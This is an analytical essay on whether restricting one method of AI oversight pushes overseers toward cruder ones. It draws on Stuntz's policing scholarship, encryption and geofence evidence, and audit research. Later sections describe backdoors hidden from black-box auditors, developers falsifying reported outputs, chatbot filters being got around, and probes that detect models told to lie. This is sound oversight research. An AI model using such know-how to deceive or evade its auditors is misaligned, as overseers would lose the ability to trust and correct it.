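# Whether restricting one AI oversight method shifts oversight toward cruder alternatives

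## The substitution argument and the methods it concerns

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does, why it does it and what people use it for. Overseers include the company that built the system, outside auditors, academic researchers and government regulators. They can test the system's answers, read the text it writes while working on a problem, examine the numbers inside it, read its conversations with users, or go through the company's files. Most of these methods expose information that someone would rather keep private, such as a trade secret or a user's medical worries, so laws, contracts and company policies restrict them.

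According to the substitution argument, restricting one method of gathering information makes that method harder to use, so overseers turn to other methods that are now easier by comparison. If those methods are worse, the restriction may do more harm than the intrusion it prevents. William Stuntz, a law professor at the University of Virginia and later at Harvard, developed the argument in the 1990s to explain how American police respond to limits on searches. Applying it to AI extends his work, which concerned patrol officers, house searches and street drug markets. Only evidence can settle whether the same pressures act on people who check AI systems.

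### Stuntz on the police

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Judges have used it to develop a large body of rules for the police, which they enforce mainly by excluding evidence that officers obtained illegally. Stuntz (1995), in *Privacy's Problem and the Law of Criminal Procedure*, argued that these rules focus on the wrong thing, because they deal at length with what officers may look at and listen to and hardly at all with how much force they may use.

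One of his examples is *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 Supreme Court case. A Cleveland police officer thought that three men outside a shop were planning a robbery. He grabbed one of them, Terry, spun him around, frisked him and found a gun. When Stuntz wrote, the law required an officer to have reasonable suspicion of a crime to hold someone on the street, and reasonable suspicion of a weapon to search his pockets. The second standard was harder to meet. Yet Stuntz observed that an innocent man in Terry's position would mind the rough handling and public shame far more than the discovery of what he had in his coat.

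He found the same imbalance in *Anderson v. Creighton*, in which officers looking for a robbery suspect entered a family's home. According to the family, the officers kept their guns out in front of frightened children, punched the father in the face and hit his ten-year-old daughter. The suspect was not there. Every court that discussed the family's Fourth Amendment claim asked only whether the police had sufficient grounds to enter. Stuntz concluded that the law's emphasis on privacy had "left the police underregulated" because it focused judges on the least serious injuries that police misconduct causes.

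Four years later, Stuntz added an argument about the relative cost of police tactics. His 1999 article in the *George Washington Law Review*, *The Distribution of Fourth Amendment Privacy*, opens by doubting two ideas that he took almost everyone to share: that Fourth Amendment law should protect privacy, and that the protection should grow with the size of the invasion. *The Distribution of Dignity and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), a chapter in a book of essays on Stuntz's work, quotes that opening with admiration. The most relevant passage, which the University of Vermont's debate handbook *Negative* reprints, comes later in the article. Stuntz wrote that when the law limits a tactic such as house searches, it raises the cost of that tactic and "lowers the relative cost of using other tactics that might be substitutes".

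He then reasoned that different classes of people commit different crimes, and that police must invade privacy more deeply to investigate the crimes wealthier people tend to commit. He concluded that rules that make deep invasions harder also make the crimes of the rich harder to investigate, and the crimes of the poor easier by comparison.

Stuntz's main illustration, in further extracts in the University of Vermont handbook, was drug dealing. In well-off neighbourhoods, buyers and sellers tend to meet in private homes. In poorer ones they deal on the street, where an officer may walk up to anyone and ask questions without giving a reason. Police forces cannot seriously investigate every offence, so they have to choose, and Stuntz wrote that in choosing, "the cost that matters most is relative". They therefore put more effort into policing the street. In this account, officers move from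 one tactic to another, and the burden of policing moves from the householders whom the rule protects to the people who face the extra patrols.

Stuntz said these effects occurred at the margin and called their precise size "unknown, and probably unknowable". He claimed only that it was plausible that Fourth Amendment law had helped to shape the prison population. He also confined the argument to local police. Federal agents deal with a different mix of crimes under different political and financial constraints, and he thought Fourth Amendment law probably had little influence on how they spend their time.

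That second limit is useful when applying the argument to AI. The relative time and money that methods require govern the choices of an overseer who is short of either and has a real alternative. This would describe an outside auditor with a fixed fee and three weeks to finish better than a large company checking its own model, since the company already has every kind of access and can often use several methods at once.

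The substitution argument depends on points from both the 1995 and 1999 articles. The 1999 point about relative burdens explains why overseers would switch from one method to another, but gives no reason to think the new method is worse. In Stuntz's account, the street stop is worse because judges regulate it so lightly, a point he made in 1995. Anyone who applies the argument to AI therefore has to show both that overseers switched methods and that the replacement does more harm or finds less.

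### What overseers of AI can look at

A system's outputs are the easiest material to obtain. These are the answers it gives, the code it writes and the steps it takes with other software, and anyone with an account can collect them. Outputs show what a system does in the situations a tester thought to try, but not what it would do in others.

Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text they write while working towards an answer. A trace can contain a mistake or a plan that never appears in the final answer. With many commercial models, the developer decides who may read the trace, and outsiders see a summary or nothing.

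A model's internals are its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes each time it runs. Neither can be read like text, so researchers look for patterns in them, for instance by training a simple detector on the activations to recognise when a model is handling a dangerous request. Internals are the closest thing researchers have to the causes of a model's behaviour. They are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, since anyone who copies the weights has copied the model.

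User conversations show what people do with a system, including abuses that no tester imagined. Most users pose no danger to anyone, but an overseer who reads conversations in bulk to find the few that involve abuse will also read theirs.

Finally, there are the company's own records, such as its training data, source code, internal test results and notes of safety decisions, along with the memories of its staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of the most capable systems need this kind of material, including details of how computing power is allocated and interviews with employees, as well as access to model internals. They reason that risk comes from how software, hardware and company governance interact. A model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released. They use the term "abstraction error" for drawing conclusions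 about a whole organisation from a test of one component.

They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Whether one kind of evidence can replace another depends on the risk. Tests of outputs bear directly on unintended behaviour, but they cannot establish whether a company stores its weights safely. That requires records and inspections, and an auditor who loses access to the records has no alternative.

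Specialists sort access to the model itself into levels. With black-box access, an overseer sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access covers all of the model's internals, so the overseer can inspect the weights and activations and run experiments on them. Outside-the-box access is a separate category that covers training data, code, documents and internal test results. An auditor may have read every internal document and still have only black-box access to the model.

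Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, which grades how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more non-public information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not consider the top two levels feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

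Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments now use public information and publicly available products. Developers that grant more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

This is an important difference from policing, where a suspect does not negotiate the terms on which officers enter his house. The closest parallel in Stuntz's account is that money buys some protection, since a detached house with a yard keeps the police farther away than a flat on a shared hallway, where an officer may stand and listen. An AI developer has much more control. It can make the most revealing method expensive for outsiders and leave the least revealing one open to any paying customer. Restrictions on AI oversight can therefore come from the developer being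 examined as well as from legislators and courts, and the developer's reasons may have little to do with anyone's privacy.

### Two meanings of "cruder"

One oversight method can be cruder than another in two senses. It may reveal less about why a system behaves as it does, or it may burden more people and uses that pose no danger while giving the same protection. The second sense requires equal protection because a method that burdens twice as many people may also prevent far more harm, in which case the methods differ in more than crudeness.

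A method is often cruder in only one of the two senses, and a method that is cruder in either sense can still be less intrusive. Suppose that an auditor loses access to a model's internals and tests its outputs instead. The new method is cruder in the first sense because it reveals less about causes, but it is also less intrusive because it doesn't expose the developer's secrets. Or suppose that a company stops reviewing suspicious conversations about chemistry and programs its chatbot to refuse every question about a whole class of chemicals. This is cruder in the second sense because farmers and students who meant no harm no longer get answers, but nobody at the company reads their messages any more. Some users would prefer this and others would hate it. Calling a replacement "worse" without saying in which respect leaves out most of what people disagree about.

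Weighing the harms of two methods can be hard, as a proposal about policing shows. In *Local Policing After the Terror*, Stuntz (2002) suggested letting police stop whole groups of people who happen to be in one place at one time, such as everyone who drives through a certain intersection on a certain afternoon, without suspecting any of them. Such a checkpoint stops many more innocent drivers than an officer who picks out one car, but Stuntz thought it did less harm in total. It singles nobody out, and he thought much of the injury in an ordinary stop comes from being singled out. He also expected voters to keep group stops in check more easily, since everyone can see them.

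### A worked example

An example with invented figures makes the logic easier to check. Suppose each fault an overseer finds in an AI system is worth 10 to the overseer, who can afford only one method. Method A costs 20 and finds 5 faults, for a net benefit of 50 − 20 = 30. Method B costs 15 and finds 3 faults, for a net benefit of 30 − 15 = 15, so the overseer uses A.

Now a new rule raises the cost of A to 40. Method A still finds 5 faults, but its net benefit falls to 10. Method B still nets 15, so the overseer switches to it. B is unchanged and still costs 15, but that is now three-eighths of A's cost instead of three-quarters. The overseer now finds 3 faults instead of 5, leaving 2 more in the system.

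Whether the overseer switches depends on how much the cost rises. Method A nets 50 minus its cost, so it nets more than 15 as long as it costs less than 35. If the rule had raised the cost only to 30, the overseer would have kept using A and paid the extra 10.

Whether the overseer switches to B depends just as much on how good B is. If B finds only 1 fault, it nets 10 − 15 = −5, and the overseer stays with A even when A costs 40. If the cost of A rises to 60, A nets −10. Both methods then lose money, so the overseer does better by using neither.

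| Situation | Cost of A | Net benefit of A | Faults B finds | Net benefit of B | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20 | 30 | 3 | 15 | Uses A |
| Light restriction | 30 | 20 | 3 | 15 | Uses A and pays more |
| Heavier restriction | 40 | 10 | 3 | 15 | Switches to B |
| Heavier restriction, weak alternative | 40 | 10 | 1 | −5 | Uses A and pays more |
| Severe restriction, weak alternative | 60 | −10 | 1 | −5 | Stops |

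These numbers show a difficulty for the substitution argument. The less useful a replacement is to the overseer, the less likely the overseer is to adopt it. The argument is most persuasive when the replacement is nearly as useful to the overseer as the original but harms other people.

Stuntz saw this in policing. He wrote that when officers stop people partly on the basis of race, the police get the benefits, while the burdens fall on the people stopped and reach the police only partially, through politics. The same can happen in the example if method B imposes a burden of 10 on users who have done nothing wrong and method A imposes none. When A costs 40, it is worth 10 to everyone taken together and B is worth 15 − 10 = 5, so A is the better choice overall. But the overseer does not bear the users' burden, and so compares B's 15 with A's 10 and chooses B.

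The example also assumes that the two methods are substitutes, so that B can do A's work when A becomes too expensive. Some methods are instead complements, which work better together. An auditor who has studied a model's training data may know which questions to ask the model. Without that data, the auditor's tests of the outputs get worse. If the methods in the table were complements, restricting A would reduce the number of faults B finds from 3 to 1, leaving the overseer without a good alternative.

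The arithmetic leaves out the good that the rule does. Legislators presumably restricted method A to protect something, perhaps the privacy of users or the security of the weights, and that protection might be worth losing 2 faults out of 5. The substitution argument identifies a drawback that the makers of a rule may have overlooked, but it does not settle whether they should have made the rule.

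### What a restriction can lead to

Switching to another method is only one possible result of a restriction. The overseer may accept the added burden and keep using the restricted method, or do less oversight. Someone may stop the activity being overseen. The restriction may also prompt someone to develop a new, less intrusive method. Stuntz's writings on the police contain an example or a close parallel for each.

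His example of street drug markets is the standard case of a switch. Stuntz described a more devious one in his 1995 discussion of *New York v. Burger*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let police inspect car junkyards without any suspicion of wrongdoing. He asked what would have happened if the Court had required probable cause (a fair probability of finding evidence of a violation). The state could have passed detailed regulations on every aspect of the business, including its fences, tools and number of employees, with no intention of enforcing them. Every junkyard would then have been breaking some rule at any given time, and the police could have searched whenever they liked. The junkyards would have had no more privacy than before, despite the probable cause requirement. New York had no need to try this after the Court's decision, but the thought experiment shows that an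 overseer may respond to a limit by finding another legal route to the same information.

The least dramatic result of restricting a method may be that people keep using it and do the extra work required. American police still search houses, although they usually need a judge's warrant and must show probable cause to get one. Stuntz cited a study of the warrant process in which roughly 74 to 89 per cent of searches under a warrant turned up at least some of the evidence that the warrant named. He took the figure as a sign that officers and magistrates can apply a vague standard with some success. It also suggests that extra requirements can improve a method by discouraging searches that have little chance of finding anything. The figure does not measure how many worthwhile searches the police gave up because of the work needed to get a warrant.

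Stuntz suspected that legal limits on police foot patrols had led to less oversight. Until the 1960s, American vagrancy and loitering laws covered almost any behaviour in public, so an officer on foot could lawfully seize nearly anyone. Courts struck those laws down in the late 1960s and early 1970s. After that, an officer needed specific grounds to hold someone on the street, but the purpose of preventive patrol was to step in before such grounds existed. The police gained little from each of these small interventions, so even a slight legal risk deterred them, and they withdrew into cars and waited for crimes to happen.

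Stuntz added that the story was more complicated. In his account, the move to cars was already under way, and the new legal limits accelerated it. Crime rates were also rising, and concern about racism may have led largely white police forces to reduce their presence in black neighbourhoods. Similarly, if auditors of AI systems use one method less and another more after a restriction, the restriction may have caused the change, or the auditors may have had other reasons for it.

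Another extract in the University of Vermont handbook describes a similar retreat, this time in response to lawsuits. A city that must pay large damages for police misconduct cannot recover the money by charging the people who benefit from police protection, so it may send fewer officers to the areas where lawsuits are most likely. The extract compares this with a city that faces heavy liability for a public swimming pool and closes it. The pool is the clearest parallel for halting an activity altogether. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer that can no longer check a model in a way it trusts, and so holds back the release or stops the training. Such a halt might protect the public better than any inspection would, but it might also deprive people of something useful to avoid a small risk.

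The remaining possibility is a new method that intrudes less. Stuntz's 2002 essay is largely a search for such methods, and he uses the substitution argument to promote them. He described the power to stop groups as "a bribe (of the healthy sort)", intended to draw police away from more harmful tactics by making a milder one easier to use. For information gathering, he proposed letting police see more than the law then allowed, in exchange for limits on what they could do with what they saw. He complained that existing rules protected privacy either completely or not at all. In his example, either no officer could look inside a glove compartment, or officers could look and then put the contents on the evening news.

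Brundage and colleagues suggest comparable arrangements for AI audits. A few members of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If information is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors only a summary. The auditors would then have to trust the summary, even though the higher assurance levels are meant to let them take less of what they receive on trust. Brundage and colleagues call for investment in research and early trials to make those levels practical.

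## Encrypted phones: what investigators did instead

Encryption offers the longest record outside AI of what investigators do when they lose a source of information. Encrypting a message or file scrambles it so that only someone with the right key, a long string of ones and zeros, can read it. Few people did this when it took effort, but during the 2010s phone makers and messaging companies made it automatic. Most Americans came to own smartphones that encrypt their contents when locked, and WhatsApp, with more than a billion users, began encrypting messages all the way from sender to recipient.

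Encryption blocked two of the usual ways police gathered evidence. With a warrant, they could still seize a phone but could not read it without the passcode, and with a wiretap order, they could still intercept a message but saw only scrambled text. James Comey, then director of the FBI, called the problem "going dark" in a 2014 speech, and he told Congress in 2015 that encryption was hiding communications that the police had once been able to intercept. Critics replied that investigators had more data than ever, and some spoke of a golden age of surveillance. The two sides disagreed about whether other evidence could replace the lost messages, in which case encryption would do little to hinder the police.

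An officer who shows a judge good cause can get past the legal limits that Stuntz described, but not past encryption. Private companies imposed encryption through the design of their products, though, and in that respect it resembles restrictions on AI oversight.

### Where else the evidence could be

Andrew Keane Woods (2017), in *Encryption Substitutes*, argued that the police do not mind where their evidence comes from, so policymakers should consider encryption together with the other sources of evidence available. In his account, the most important of these is metadata, the information about a message other than its content, such as its sender, recipient and time. Companies do not usually encrypt metadata, and American law sets fewer obstacles to obtaining it than to obtaining content. Woods thought metadata was often at least as useful to investigators as the messages.

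Much content also stays readable. Google and Facebook make their money from advertising, which often requires them to scan what users write, so Woods expected many services to remain unencrypted. Household devices collect data too. Woods cited a case in which Connecticut prosecutors charged a man with murder partly because his wife's fitness tracker contradicted his account of the day she died.

Woods expected a limit on one source of evidence to increase the pressure on others. In his example, French police investigate an attack in Paris by a suspect who owned an encrypted phone and used an American email service. The police will press harder to break into the phone if American law keeps the emails from them, but may leave it alone if the emails arrive promptly. Suspects can also switch: if the United States had weakened its own companies' encryption, they could have moved to one of hundreds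 of foreign services. Woods did not claim to have measured any of this, and called it an open, empirical question whether the substitutes would keep working as substitutes.

*Encryption Workarounds* (Kerr and Schneier, 2018) describes six kinds of methods investigators can use when they want the encrypted data itself. They can find the key, guess it, or compel someone to hand it over. They can also exploit a flaw in the encryption software, read the data while the device is in use, or locate an unencrypted copy.

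None of these methods always works, and investigators can never rule one out in advance. Kerr and Schneier compared them to police interrogation, in which some suspects confess and others say nothing. They had only spotty evidence on success rates. Comey had said that the FBI received 2,800 devices in the last three months of 2016 and could not get into 1,200 of them. If all the devices were encrypted, as his remarks implied, the FBI got into about 57 per cent of them.

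The workarounds also vary greatly in the resources they require. Ordering a suspect to unlock a phone takes legal pressure but no special technology, while exploiting a flaw takes rare expertise or the money to buy it. Kerr and Schneier therefore expected poorer agencies to rely on the cheaper methods and the federal government to take over some state and local investigations. They expected even federal agents to save the expensive methods for important cases. The same encryption might stop a county sheriff investigating a burglary but hardly slow the FBI in a terrorism case.

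Most of these workarounds are no cruder than reading an unlocked phone, since they yield the same data about the same suspect. An old backup may be cruder because it reveals less. Hacking can reach many more people. When investigating Playpen, a child pornography website whose visitors used anonymising software, the government took over the site and used one warrant to install tracing software on more than 1,000 computers around the world. Over 200 people were prosecuted in the United States as a result. Using a single warrant this broadly raised hard constitutional questions, but few of those targeted were bystanders, because the software went to people who had logged in to Playpen.

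### Apple and the FBI

After the terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers, Syed Farook, and a warrant to search it. Farook was dead, so no court could make him reveal the passcode. The government got a copy of the phone's contents from Apple's iCloud storage, but the last backup was from six weeks before the shooting. Guessing the passcode was risky because a security feature could erase the phone's data after repeated wrong attempts.

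In February 2016 the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to help disable that feature, which would have required Apple to write new software. Apple objected. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, called the demand "dangerous" and said it would set a precedent that weakened security for everyone with a phone. Almost every major technology company, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, filed or joined a brief supporting Apple.

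No court settled the matter. The government withdrew its request after buying a way into the phone from an unnamed company. The public details are unclear, but in Kerr and Schneier's reconstruction, the company had found a flaw that let the FBI switch off the erase feature and guess the passcode. News reports put the price at $1 million or more. By comparison, the average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

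This is unusually good evidence of a switch, because Apple refused one method and the FBI then obtained the same data by another. The replacement was more expensive but not cruder, since it opened the phone of one known attacker. Woods thought that hacking individual suspects' devices probably invades privacy less than making companies build a way in for the government, and by that standard the FBI's second method was better than its first. It may still have created a less visible risk for other people, because companies usually try to fix flaws they learn about, and an agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves other phones open to anyone else who finds it.

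Courts usually judge the burden of helping the government by the product as it exists when they issue the order. Kerr and Schneier also noted that a company that expects such orders can therefore design its products to make helping as burdensome as possible.

### What the wiretap reports count

The federal courts publish an annual count of authorised wiretaps and of those in which investigators encountered encryption. *Rising Use of Encryption Foiled the Cops a Record 9 Times* (Dissent, 2014) quoted a *Wired* article reporting that state police failed to break a suspect's encryption in nine cases in 2013, then a record. The number of state wiretaps that encountered encryption later fell from 22 in 2014 to seven in 2015. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) cited this fall to question the going-dark claim. Engadget's *US wiretap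 operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016) also gave the federal count, which was six.

Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had already objected to this use of the figures. In The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015), she said that agents who expect a suspect to use an encrypted device do not pursue the matter. If so, the reports omit the cases in which encryption had the greatest effect, because no wiretap took place. Her point was fair, but she needed numbers to support it, and an official who spoke alongside her conceded that the government had to provide a sense of the scale.

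The low numbers that critics cited in 2016 are out of date. In 2025, investigators encountered encryption in 525 of the 1,735 wiretaps that judges authorised, or about 30 per cent. Of those 525, 229 were state wiretaps and 296 were federal, and investigators could not read the messages in 486. In 2015, they encountered encryption in 13 of 4,148 wiretaps, or 0.3 per cent.

Total wiretaps fell by 58 per cent over the same decade. Wiretaps would fall if agents were giving up on those they expected to be useless, as Hess describes. But applications listing drugs as the most serious offence dropped from 3,292 to 887, which accounts for nearly the whole decline. Changes in drug enforcement could explain that drop. So could changes in how prosecutors label their cases, since 83 per cent of the 2025 applications still involved drugs in some way.

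The most recent fall in wiretap authorisations, of 24 per cent in 2025, has explanations other than encryption. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which had the largest decrease, said it had cleared a backlog of cases the year before. Homeland Security's investigators blamed government shutdowns, new priorities and staff losses. The decline does not look steady either, since the U.S. Courts had reported a rise from 2,101 wiretaps in 2023 to 2,297 in 2024. The data are also incomplete, because prosecutors often file their forms late or not at all, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The courts had no prosecutor's data for 329 of the wiretaps authorised in 2025.

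AT&T's records show which methods grew as wiretaps declined. The table compares the company's *Transparency Report* (2019) with its 2024 report and its report for late 2025. Each column covers six months.

| Legal demands to AT&T | Jan–June 2019 | Jan–June 2024 | July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps | 1,309 | 748 | 544 |
| Numbers a phone calls or is called by, in real time | 3,129 | 4,974 | 5,794 |
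| Stored content, such as texts and voicemail | 4,687 | 10,059 | 11,506 |
| A phone's location in real time | 5,669 | 9,812 | 11,140 |
| All phones near a cell tower | 1,497 | 5,477 | 7,613 |

Wiretap demands to AT&T fell by 58 per cent over this period, while every other kind of demand in the table grew by at least 85 per cent. We would expect this pattern from Woods's account, but encryption may not have caused it. A wiretap runs for 47 days on average and someone has to monitor it, so police might have turned to cheaper records even if every message had stayed readable. To separate the two possible causes, one would have to compare similar investigations with and without targets who used encryption.

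Most of these replacements are at least as targeted as a wiretap. A demand for one suspect's location or call records is cruder in that it reveals less than a recording of his conversations, but it also intrudes less on him and the people he talks to. The cell tower searches are less targeted, because they start with a place and collect the numbers of everyone whose phone was there.

### Cell towers after Google's change

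For several years, police could use geofence warrants to find out more precisely who had been near a crime. The case that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the building in the half-hour before or after the robbery. Google first supplied locations without names. After police narrowed the list in stages, Google identified three users, including Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

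In December 2023 Google announced changes that would close this route. EFF, a digital-rights group, reported that phones would by default store users' location history and delete it after three months, and that Google would encrypt any backups so that it could not read them. Google had previously kept the data for at least 18 months. Welty, in *Recent Developments Concerning Geofence Warrants*, remarked that only Google knew whether it made the changes to protect its users or to avoid the work of answering warrants.

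Observers disagreed about what the police would do next. Welty pointed out that other technology companies still stored location data and that tower searches remained available. He also thought police might find it easier to get a warrant for a user's phone now that the history was on it. A phone warrant helps only when police already have a suspect, whereas a geofence warrant helps them find one. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil-liberties group, thought geofence searches would probably become less common, because no other known collector of location data had as many customers as Google.

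Demands for tower searches rose after Google's announcement, but they had already been rising for a decade before it. AT&T received 1,034 in 2013, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *AT&T's First Transparency Report Reveals Warrantless Demands for Customer Data*. The security company Sophos relayed figures showing that Verizon's count rose from 3,200 in 2013 to 14,630 in 2016.

AT&T's half-yearly count of demands grew by about 30 per cent a year between early 2019 and early 2024, and by about 25 per cent a year from then until late 2025. Percentage growth slowed slightly, but the yearly increase in the count rose from roughly 800 demands to 1,400. These figures show no obvious jump, but three readings from one company cannot establish whether the rise sped up, especially as Google made its change gradually.

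T-Mobile's records contain a better hint of substitution. The company now reports "area dumps", which, much like a geofence warrant, identify subscribers who were near a particular place at a particular time. They are absent from the examples of historical location information in T-Mobile's *2023 Transparency Report* (2024) but appear in its *Transparency Report for 2024*. The *Transparency Report for 2025* (2026) counts 54,198 area dumps, more than three times the 16,793 tower dumps. The timing fits a shift away from Google, but it would also fit a new service that police would have used anyway, or a new label for something T-Mobile already did. A single year's count is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

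If police did replace geofence warrants with tower searches, the replacement was cruder in some ways. According to the Supreme Court, Google could place a phone within about 20 metres, whereas tower records place it in a sector of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The circle around the credit union covered about 0.03 square miles, so the smallest sector is more than four times as large and the largest nearly 150 times. A tower search also gives police phone numbers straight away, whereas Google's procedure began with an anonymous stage. In late 2025 the average demand to AT&T covered about four searches, each covering 1 hour 18 minutes, and AT&T does not record how many people's numbers it hands over.

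Yet geofence warrants were also broad. Chatrie's lawyers objected that Google had to search the location data of millions of users to find the few near the bank. A tower search covers only one company's customers whose phones used the tower. Which method burdens more innocent people depends on whether a computer's search of someone's records counts as a burden when no police officer sees them.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that obtaining a person's location history from Google is a search under the Fourth Amendment. Fritze (2026) reported in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* that the vote was 6–3 and that police will need a warrant for such data. The Court left it to lower courts to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was good enough. T-Mobile already requires probable cause for tower and area dumps. AT&T requires a probable-cause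 warrant for an individual phone's location, except in emergencies, but will search a tower with either a warrant or "a court order". If a judge can issue that order on weaker grounds, police may find it easier to get the numbers of everyone near a tower than to learn where one suspect went.

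## Audits without access to model internals

Auditors who cannot examine a model's weights and activations can still ask it more questions, use more computing power to analyse its answers, or spend more time reading them. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well these options substitute for access to the model's internals.

A method that replaced access to a model's internals would be cruder mainly because auditors would learn less from it. It would not have to burden harmless users, because auditors can test the model with questions they write themselves.

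### The case for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only inputs and outputs miss too much. As far as the public knew at the time, the outside auditors whom leading developers had invited worked mainly this way.

A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors without access to the model's internals have to guess which ones matter. They may never find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Auditors with white-box access can search more efficiently. They can use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output, to calculate which changes are likely to make the model fail.

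Auditors who see only outputs also have to judge the whole product at once. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model itself is safe, or because a separate filter blocks the reply. These cases look the same from outside, but in the second, the chatbot becomes dangerous once someone gets around the filter. Auditors with access to the separate parts could test each on its own.

Casper and colleagues also worried about misleading results. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer that knows the tests in advance can change the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

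Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have access that goes well beyond reading activations. White-box auditors could train a model further to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't show in ordinary use. Training data and internal documents would help them decide what to test. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues described "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. This would protect the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret, while restricting the audit much less than a ban on looking inside the model would.

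When Google lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated. Google was discussing code rather than weights, but its claim implies that a good substitute exists, and Google would benefit if auditors accepted one.

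Neither side had measured how much less audits find without access to model internals. Casper and colleagues listed the techniques that auditors cannot use without this access, but losing a technique matters little if another one finds the same faults.

### Trading access for data

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tries to measure what an audit requires. The researchers chose audit questions whose answers they already knew and trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to stand in for the auditor. The probe receives whatever information an auditor would have and produces a verdict.

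They then varied three resources. The first was access to the model. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each computing new activations from those of the layer before. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final answer. At the next, it also receives the raw score or probabilities behind that answer. After that, it receives the activations of the hidden layers between input and output, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. The second resource was data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can make. The third was computing power, represented by the size of the probe.

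Goyal and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of the three and scored it on cases it had not been trained on. They plotted the scores as level curves, each joining combinations that give an equally good audit. If one curve passes through both "much access, little data" and "little access, much data", auditors can trade access for data. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, extra access does not improve the audit.

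These curves show how much of one resource an auditor would need to replace another, but not what either resource costs. They therefore cover only the technical part of the choice that Stuntz attributed to the police.

### Fairness, false reports and lies

The first audit question was how much a model's average prediction differs between two groups of people. If the average is 0.7 for one group and 0.5 for the other, the fairness gap is 0.2. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and had the probes estimate the gap for classifiers left out of the probes' training.

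Access to model internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If auditors estimate it by comparing the average yes/no answers for two equally sized groups, the standard error is at most 1/√*n* with *n* queries, or 0.5 with 4 queries and 0.1 with 100. Looking inside the model does little to reduce this error, which comes from asking about too few people. A rule that denied auditors access to internals would therefore barely affect this audit, while a tight limit on queries could ruin it.

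The second question was whether a developer had reported the model's real answers. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, and the bank tells the auditor that the model approved her. To make the lie convincing, the bank sends the model's response to a very similar applicant, whom it approved about as confidently as it rejected the first. Goyal and colleagues built false responses this way for 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether probes could distinguish them from honest responses.

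Each probe's score was its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Probes that received only the model's predictions stayed near 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Every query had one honest answer and one false answer, which were always opposites. The honest answer could be yes for one model and no for another, so a yes or no alone did not indicate whether the response was honest.

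More access to the model improved the results, but unevenly. Averaged over all amounts of data and sizes of probe, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Together these gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is much better than guessing but a poor basis for accusing a developer of fraud. More queries improved the results further, up to about 100 per model.

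Auditors can measure a fairness gap from outputs alone only if those outputs are genuine, and in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, predictions alone gave no sign of whether they were. Auditors might be able to check by comparing the reported answers with those that ordinary customers receive. Otherwise they have to trust the company they are auditing. A developer could also falsify the model's internals. The false responses in the experiment included real activations from the substituted input, so Goyal and colleagues did not test a developer who invents the activations as well. They think this would be harder than changing an answer, and that catching it would take a more sophisticated probe.

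Their third question was whether a language model's reply is a lie. They used four existing models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and a public collection of labelled conversations. A user asks whether a statement is true, and the model is told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instructions. The average scores were as follows.

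| Conversations available to the auditor | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

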